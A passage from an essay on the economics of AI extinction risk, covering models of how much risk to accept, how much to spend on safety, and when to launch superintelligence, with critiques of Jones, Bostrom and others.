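Jones's second model assumes that a world without AI faces no extinction risk, so rejecting AI is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise the literature more generally for making this assumption. If dangerous technologies already exist, further progress may reduce total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to want more safety.

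The second model can include this, because a hazard rate has the same effect on welfare as mortality. Suppose the world without AI faces an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a successful AI would remove it. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent. If instead the world without AI is safe and AI brings a lasting risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable one-time risk falls almost to zero. In both cases, the small permanent change in the hazard rate affects welfare about as much as the entire gain from 10 per cent growth.

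Growiec and Prettner believe AI is much more likely to raise the hazard rate than to lower it. They put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at hundreds of thousands of years or more, and think AI without a safety guarantee would probably reduce it to decades. In their model, if the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 should never use AI.

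Jones's planner also has to decide immediately. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculation applies once the risk can fall no further. Houlden added a pause to the simple model, first considering a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard rate. If the pause lowered the hazard rate to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, it raised welfare by up to 3.27 per cent in some cases with a low γ. In the other cases, it slightly reduced welfare because it delayed the growth.

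He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard rate falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. In one case the best pause was five years, which cut the hazard rate from 1 to 0.6 per cent. In another it was 13 years, which cut the rate to 0.27 per cent. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had settled on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so he had been too pessimistic about waiting.

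In the second model, a small reduction in risk is also enough to justify waiting. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings a 4 per cent risk of extinction below about 3.9 per cent. With γ = 1, where growth is worth more, the risk would have to fall to about 3.3 per cent. These figures leave out anything people would learn about the risk during the delay, and any cures that would come too late for people now alive.

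### Whose γ?

A model with a single planner leaves out disagreements that would remain even if everyone had the same information about AI. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average American's consumption, and 13 years to someone with twice the average. If both expected 10 per cent growth, the poorer person would accept a hazard rate of up to 4 per cent a year, and the richer one only up to 0.8 per cent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article republished by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones accordingly suggested that poor countries might be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI.

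The people who build AI are mostly rich, but they may have an unusually low γ. Jones suggested that entrepreneurs might take gambles that the average person would refuse. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, perhaps under pressure from competitors.

In the simple model, suppose that a developer with γ = 1 controls the AI, everyone else has γ = 2, and the hazard rate is 1 per cent. The developer would run the AI for 40 years, but everyone else would want to stop after four and a half. If the developer prevails, the others face a 33 per cent chance of extinction in return for wealth that adds less than one unit to their utility. Compared with never using the AI, this is as bad for them as permanently losing 57 per cent of their consumption.

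## How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner who would rather not use AI may have no choice, because companies may build it anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took AI's arrival as given and asked how much to spend on making it safer. The paper is now a chapter in a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists.

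Jones starts with a rough calculation. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000), but people could spread the payment out, since it buys a chance of perhaps 40 more years of life. It comes to about 12 per cent of income a year over ten years, or about 6 per cent over twenty.

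Those percentages are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### From a value of life to a budget

Each person in Jones's model divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability $p$, which falls as spending on safety rises. People care only about their own remaining lives. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety adds no more to their expected welfare than another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

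$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times p\times V,$$

where $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their consumption. At $10 million, a life is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

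In practice η would change as the easiest safety measures ran out. Jones's full model therefore uses a curve, which can be written as

$$p=p_0\left[(1-\phi)+\phi(1-\xi)^X\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and $X$ is total spending in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk. At baseline, $p_0$ is 1 per cent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5 per cent.

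With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 1 per cent, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change from baseline | Best budget, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
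| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, because less money removes most of the removable risk. The last row gives weight to a future population the same size as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American.

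Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these simulations.

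Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In Jones's model, the baseline budget falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk.

The inputs for effectiveness are assumptions, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Using a uniform range from 0 to 0.99 for ξ reflects that uncertainty but provides no evidence about the true value.

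### Ten years of spending, one life

The baseline budget is inconsistent with Jones's initial calculation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating the risk would be worth $100,000, which is less than the cost.

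The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. People give up the share $s$ in each of ten years, but the model counts only one year of lost consumption. It should either count all ten years or measure the value of life in ten-year periods, which would make $V$ about 18 instead of 180.

Jones's test for whether the best budget is zero has the same problem. He multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the length of the period in years (10), and what people would pay to remove all the removable risk (0.6 years of GDP). The product is 3, well above 1, the threshold for spending anything. But spending a year's GDP buys the same safety whether people pay it in one year or over ten, so he should not multiply by 10. Without the 10, the product is 0.3, and the best budget at baseline is zero. A more exact calculation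 puts the return on the first dollar at 42 cents.

If the period is ten years, Jones's budgets are right for risks ten times as large as the ones he gives. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP if the risk is 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent. At baseline effectiveness, safety spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. A rough calculation with Jones's ranges suggests that spending nothing would be best in more than four out of five simulations. In another set of his simulations, where the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, some spending would be worthwhile in about half.

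The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases Jones considers. With consistent units, that conclusion holds only if the risk is several per cent, as many AI researchers estimate in surveys, or if safety work achieves more per dollar than the baseline assumes.

The second possibility is realistic for small budgets. In Jones's curve, the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the hundredth billion. If a field has barely started, its first billion may reduce risk far more than the curve implies, and a case for spending much less than 1 per cent of GDP does not depend on the curve.

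### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones checks his numbers against the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans. People cut back so much on ordinary activity that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. If Americans accepted that loss in response to a 0.3 per cent risk of death, the same ratio gives about 13 per cent of a year's GDP for a 1 per cent risk, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society should have been willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 per cent.

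He admits the parallel is limited. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount to lose. People who stayed at home also protected themselves immediately, whereas a person who pays for AI safety research gets almost no protection from their own contribution.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper for the NBER, raised further doubts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023). (The date on his slides must be a slip, since the paper is from 2025.) He noted that the pandemic's deaths were plain to see and its costs well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. He suggested climate change as another comparison, since it has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. The United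 States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting it. That range includes Jones's 1 per cent, but current spending on climate change doesn't show that the amount is right for either danger.

Lashkari also questioned whether safety and development are separate choices. In Jones's model, the planner buys safety while AI advances at its own pace. Most of the measures that AI researchers propose would also affect development, so their cost includes any benefits they delay or prevent. If a rule slowed AI by a year, the lost growth could be the largest cost, but a safety budget would not include it. The previous section's models of waiting are a better guide to such a rule than a formula for $s$.

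His other suggestion was to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An ambiguity-averse planner chooses the policy with the best worst case across that range. If the risk might be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the planner acts as if it were 5 per cent and, on the corrected version of Jones's model, spends 8.3 per cent of GDP instead of nothing. But the planner is also unsure whether safety spending works. If the range includes a case in which the risk is high and spending has no effect on it, that is the worst case whatever the planner spends, so the best policy is to spend nothing. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports a large budget only if the planner is confident that spending reduces the risk.

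Lashkari's list includes some bad outcomes that don't involve death, such as mass unemployment or a few people gaining control of the economy and the state. Jones's method leaves these out because the value of a statistical life doesn't put a price on them.

### What an ordinary government budget would buy

Shulman and Thornley propose a much smaller ten-year package, which would cost less than $400 billion and, they assume, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their starting point is close to Jones's. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

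AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, or $1 billion a year. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. The two papers agree that the government spends too little, but they support budgets that differ by a factor of nearly 300.

The table shows how far each budget would have to reduce each American's risk of death to break even. That reduction is the cost per American divided by $10 million. This calculation ignores discounting, deaths abroad and future generations.

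| Programme over ten years | Cost per American | Fall in risk needed | Fall assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $30 | 0.0003 points | no separate figure |
| Their whole package | $1,200 | 0.012 points | 0.055 points |
| 1% of GDP a year | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 0.03 points, at Jones's baseline |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $134,000 | 1.34 points | 0.33 points, at Jones's baseline |

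The AI part of the package would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by three in a million. It is hard to be confident that $10 billion of competent research would achieve less than that. A budget of 1 per cent of GDP would have to lower the risk by nearly 0.1 percentage points to pay for itself, and at Jones's baseline effectiveness it would fall short.

Shulman and Thornley assume that spending reduces risk much more effectively than Jones assumes. Their package costs about 1.4 per cent of a year's GDP, which on Jones's curve would lower the risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points, an eleventh of the 0.055 points they cautiously assume. Their best estimate of the effect is five times their cautious one, a fall of 0.5 points in the chance of catastrophe. With that estimate the benefits are more than five times the costs, and more than twenty times with a standard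 value of life and a 3 per cent discount rate. It would also mean that $400 billion removes over a quarter of the total risk they estimate for the decade, which is a strong claim to rest on judgement, but the cautious figure is enough to justify the package.

Some safety measures would be worth funding only if countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

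American guidance on regulatory analysis already has ways to handle benefits this uncertain. Under the 2003 text of Circular A-4, now back in force, agencies should use break-even analysis when they cannot quantify an important benefit, and should formally analyse the uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. These provisions apply to uncertain effects in general and set no special price or probability for extinction. At the circular's discount rates, a death prevented ten years from now counts for about three-quarters as much as one prevented today at 3 per cent, and about half as much at 7 per cent. At Jones's rate of 1 per cent, it counts for about nine-tenths as much.

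The guidance covers regulations, though, and most of Shulman and Thornley's package is public spending, which Congress has to approve. An agency could use the guidance to defend a rule that requires AI developers to test their systems, but not to obtain $10 billion for research.

### Why not count everyone who might ever live?

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, make a simpler argument for spending on safety. They point out that extinction would also prevent all later lives. As the first section noted, Shulman and Thornley think this is too much to ask of governments. If future people outnumber the living by a million to one and everyone counts equally, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth $10 million for every person now alive, more than a century of average income.

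A government that accepted this sum could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a tiny risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and who train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Citizens would also miss out on cures and other benefits of the technologies the government slowed down. Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing such a policy without the support of most voters.

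They also argue that longtermists would lose little by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives soon, so they pass the ordinary test. The measures that fail it cost more and achieve less, partly because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

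Jones finds the same pattern. When he adds some weight for future generations, the best budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67 to 0.56 per cent. Both papers, however, assume diminishing returns. If AI safety needed one very large project that achieved little until it was complete, the project might fail the ordinary test, and a longtermist government would do much better at reducing the risk.

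Public opinion may also change how much spending an ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they described a future much better than the present. If people are willing to pay for later generations' survival, analysts can count the amount they would pay as a benefit. The US Department of Justice did something similar in a rule on disabled access, considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

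### The price of removing the risk entirely

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner arrive at far larger sums. Their planner would usually refuse a risky AI (see the previous section), but here they assume nobody can stop it. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make the AI certain to be safe.

They use γ = 1 for this because higher values make the planner give up almost everything. The share of consumption that the planner keeps is then

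$$\exp\left[-p\left(v+\frac{g}{\rho}\right)\right],$$

where $p$ is the chance of immediate extinction, and $v$ (the value of a year of life), $g$ (growth with AI) and ρ (the discount rate) are as in the previous section. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that $v$ is about 10.8. With growth of 30 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a 10 per cent risk, the planner keeps 12.5 per cent of consumption and gives up 87.5 per cent.

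The high value of life that made the planner so cautious in the previous section matters less here. With $v$ at 6, as in Jones's work, the planner still gives up 80 per cent of consumption. The result depends more on growth, because $g/\rho$ adds 10 to the bracket in the exponent. If consumption grows at 30 per cent a year, a person who keeps only an eighth of it is back at today's level after seven years. Giving up 87.5 per cent forever is therefore as bad as starting the boom seven years late, and a planner might well accept that delay to avoid a 1 in 10 chance of extinction.

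Nobody could adopt it as a budget now, because most of the money would come from wealth that AI has yet to create, and safety research has to come first. The payment is also for complete and permanent safety, which nobody knows how to provide. The calculation is still informative at low risks as an upper limit on what safety is worth. With a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up 25 per cent of consumption on the same assumptions about growth and discounting. The figure is at least 12 per cent at all the rates that Growiec and Prettner try.

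### Does fear of extinction make people spend less?

A person who expects the world to end has less reason to save for old age. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that the same logic discourages spending to prevent extinction. Extinction risk adds to the discount rate, as the previous section explained, so people who come to believe that the risk is high become less willing to make long-term investments, including those that would reduce it, and this raises the risk further.

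Whether this happens depends on what the investment does. In the first section's formula, the value of the future is 1/(ρ + δ), with ρ at 2 per cent. A project that cuts the hazard rate δ by 0.1 percentage points adds 2.4 units if the rate starts at 0.1 per cent, but only 1.1 units if it starts at 1.1 per cent. The paradox holds for this project, and fear of one danger weakens the case for guarding against another. By contrast, a project that halves the hazard rate adds only 1.2 units if the rate starts at 0.1 per cent, but 6.7 units if it starts at 1 per cent.

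In Jones's model, a given safety budget removes the same fraction of the risk, however large the risk is, so the best budget rises from 8.3 to 23.2 per cent of GDP as the risk rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. It is unclear whether AI safety spending works this way. If the danger turns out to be large because the technical problem is harder than people thought, a given budget may remove a smaller fraction of it.

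Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a measure will work, they can lower their estimate of the risk as they approve it, which makes them more patient again. This is a wide exception, since few people would pay for a safety measure they did not expect to work. The paradox is more convincing for slow investments with a doubtful payoff, such as basic research into how AI systems reason.

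Impatience may do more to hold spending down. One analysis pooled many experiments and found that adults discount the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. Economists usually assume about 5 per cent in models of whole economies. A dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 61 cents today at 5 per cent, but only 6 cents at 33 per cent. Voters that impatient would see little point in paying now to avoid a disaster in the next decade, even if they accepted the experts' estimates.

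### Actual spending

The available estimates of safety spending are several years old. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, relying on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Growiec and Prettner cite a figure of about $50 million for 2020 and a count of around 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022. They also cite a 2024 estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. They expect that the number of alignment researchers has grown since 2022, but so has the number of people making AI more capable.

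At $100 million a year, the whole world would be spending a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley suggest for the United States alone, and less than 0.0005 per cent of American GDP. That figure could be far too low for 2026, but even $10 billion a year, a hundred times as much, would be about 0.036 per cent of GDP, still short of Jones's recommendation. It would be ten times what Shulman and Thornley propose, though, so the old estimates are not enough to tell whether the world still spends too little by that standard.

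What counts as safety spending is also uncertain. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could count as either safety spending or product development. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP, so a safety budget of that size would have matched the industry's entire investment then.

Money alone could not have expanded the field that quickly. One per cent of American GDP would have come to $700 million for each of the 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Most of it would have had to go on training new researchers, buying computing power or hiring people away from work on more capable AI. Hiring them away might reduce the risk by slowing development, even if their safety research achieved nothing.

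## When to build superintelligence

In Jones's model, a planner accepts far more extinction risk if AI lengthens lives than if it only makes people richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asked when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Longer lives are central to his calculation, which counts only people now alive.

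Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient, but the disease will be fatal without it, and the patient can wait for a better surgeon. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, so people aren't safe without superintelligence either.

### Now or never

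Suppose first that people must launch now or never. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

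$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that, on these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, but that this does not establish what risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, the lower value people may put on distant years, and differences between people.

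### Choosing a date

Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk. Suppose the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$, so that a launch after $t$ years has a risk of $p_0e^{-rt}$. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

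If launching superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year makes a safe launch about 2 percentage points more likely. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is only about eight months, when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent.

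If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting gains them too little safety. Bostrom then adds three refinements, and each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
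|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. It also lowers the 97 per cent figure. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and nothing else changed, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 per cent.

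The better life would be after the launch, the sooner people should launch, but only up to a point. Past that point, the timing depends on their chance of living to see it. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should not launch immediately at a risk above 34 per cent, however good life would become.

The quality of life after the launch can also determine whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the best wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. If life is no better after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

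The last refinement reflects the idea that ten more years mean less to someone who already expects centuries. Bostrom applies the utility function from the first section to years of life instead of consumption, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. This lengthens the waits again, though a person with that curvature would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Most people would probably refuse, in which case the best waits are longer than the table shows. The function can't represent extreme caution, however, because at a curvature of 1 or more immediate death becomes infinitely bad, as zero consumption did in Weitzman's model.

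Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on particular numbers, and the last column of the table supports him. When safety improves slowly, plausible changes in the assumptions move the best date from now to 2055, back to now, and then to about 2030.

### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs widely from person to person. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, and only life expectancy is considered, then by Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left should want to launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

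Policy analysts sometimes give extra weight to gains for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best date for building superintelligence earlier, because the old and the sick are badly off and may not live to benefit from a later date. The size of the effect, and possibly its direction, depends on who counts as badly off. The date moves earlier if the extra weight goes to the old because they have few years left, but later if it goes to the young because they have lived few years.

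Bostrom rejects a third view, that about seventy years make a full life and more add little. Accepting it would delay the launch considerably, since the young would have the most to lose and the old little to gain. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

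### Fast development, then a pause

The discussion so far has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects the rate to change once a system is ready to launch, because researchers who could previously study only weaker systems can then test the real one, change it and use its help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent from then on. The first 16 months cut the risk by almost half. At the 5 per cent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

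If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. If people could also speed up development, in both cases they should skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today is 80 per cent, they should still take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

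The 1.3-year pause ends exactly when the assumed period of rapid progress ends, so the result depends on a schedule that nobody has measured. The model also assumes that the only safety loss from faster development is the work that would have been done in the skipped years. If developers work less carefully to go faster, the finished system could be more dangerous than the model predicts. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, which is too short a lead for the pause he recommends unless others agree to stop too.

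He also considers safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. People then need a rule for responding to the results, rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Testing helps in both cases, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

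Bostrom warns that a badly timed or badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A national moratorium could push development abroad or into an exempt military programme. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. A global ban would avoid some of these problems, but it could become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power.

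Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A critic on LessWrong replied that several of the harms Bostrom lists come from failing to achieve a real pause. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the harms and says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

The best pause is also shorter if the world becomes more dangerous while people wait. Systems just short of superintelligence might help terrorists make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. If the death rate doubled once a system was ready, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months.

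### The people the calculation leaves out

Most of the dispute on LessWrong was about future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared ignoring them to being indifferent to killing others in order to live longer. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. The now-or-never formula does imply that a generation should accept a 5 per cent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95 per cent chance of extinction.

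Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this view as the whole of morality. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately, as he did in earlier papers for the view that counts everyone who might ever live. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they weighed all future people equally. Habryka replied that governments can regard extinction as a disaster without caring equally about present and future people. He was confident that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive today went on to live happily.

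Another critic built on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the now-or-never formula would justify killing up to 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants and extinction does not. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such a lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. His first reply depends on a moral distinction that life-expectancy calculations leave out.

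Even a person-affecting view can give weight to the future, because people now alive may want humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's measure omits this wish, along with people's hopes for their children and their desire to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had already discussed family ties in the paper. He thinks their effects roughly cancel out, because the old care about grandchildren who have time to wait, while the young care about parents who don't. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

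A commenter tried to estimate how much that wish would matter, using Bostrom's simplest model of waiting. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. Where the best wait is short, waiting longer can therefore greatly reduce the risk of extinction at a small loss to people now alive.

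People might not make even this sacrifice. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates, and to the survey described in the previous section, in which most people did not at first judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Their answers changed when the researchers drew attention to the long term, so their initial answers may not reflect what they want after thinking about it.

### Longer lives by other means

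Bostrom's main results assume that without superintelligence people have about 40 years left. Critics complained that he treats other ways to extend life as a side case and gives no probability that they will work. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, his formula gives a best wait of eight months, but that would rise to 8.6 years if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years.

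The paper considers a sudden fall in mortality. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if people stop ageing as soon as the system is ready. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that it has been slow so far. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counts this as another reason to pause late, once such AI exists.

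Several critics also mentioned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. If it worked, people who died before superintelligence was built could be revived afterward. Bostrom replied that the social obstacles were formidable. He thought there was at least a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, yet hardly anyone uses them.

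Others doubted that everyone would receive the longer lives. If a fifth of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the now-or-never limit would fall only from 97 to 87 per cent. If just one person in a hundred got 1,400 years, it would fall to 25 per cent. Superintelligence could also leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and none of Bostrom's models includes that outcome.

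### Risk per year and risk per advance

In Bostrom's models, waiting is harmful mainly because individuals die in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask instead how the speed of technological development affects the chance that civilisation survives. The answer depends on whether danger accumulates with time or with technological progress.

State risk builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. For example, every year with nuclear weapons adds to the chance of a nuclear war, even if nobody invents anything. Transition risk comes with each new advance. Starting the RHIC particle collider carried this kind of risk, as does launching a superintelligence that might escape control.

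Faster development reduces state risk if it leads sooner to technologies that remove the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in an earlier version of their paper that acceleration means spending less time at each level of technology. Faster development does not reduce transition risk, because people still have to make the same advances, and it may increase that risk if it leaves less time for precautions.

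Suppose the world must get through a dangerous period that lasts 100 years at the present speed, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year. To reach safety, people must make ten advances, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. The table shows the total risk at different speeds, first if the risk from each advance stays the same and then if it rises in proportion to the speed.

| Speed of development | Length of dangerous period | Total risk if each advance carries 1% | Total risk if haste makes advances riskier |
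|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 200 years | 39% | 36% |
| Present speed | 100 years | 26% | 26% |
| Twice the present speed | 50 years | 18% | 26% |
| Four times the present speed | 25 years | 14% | 37% |

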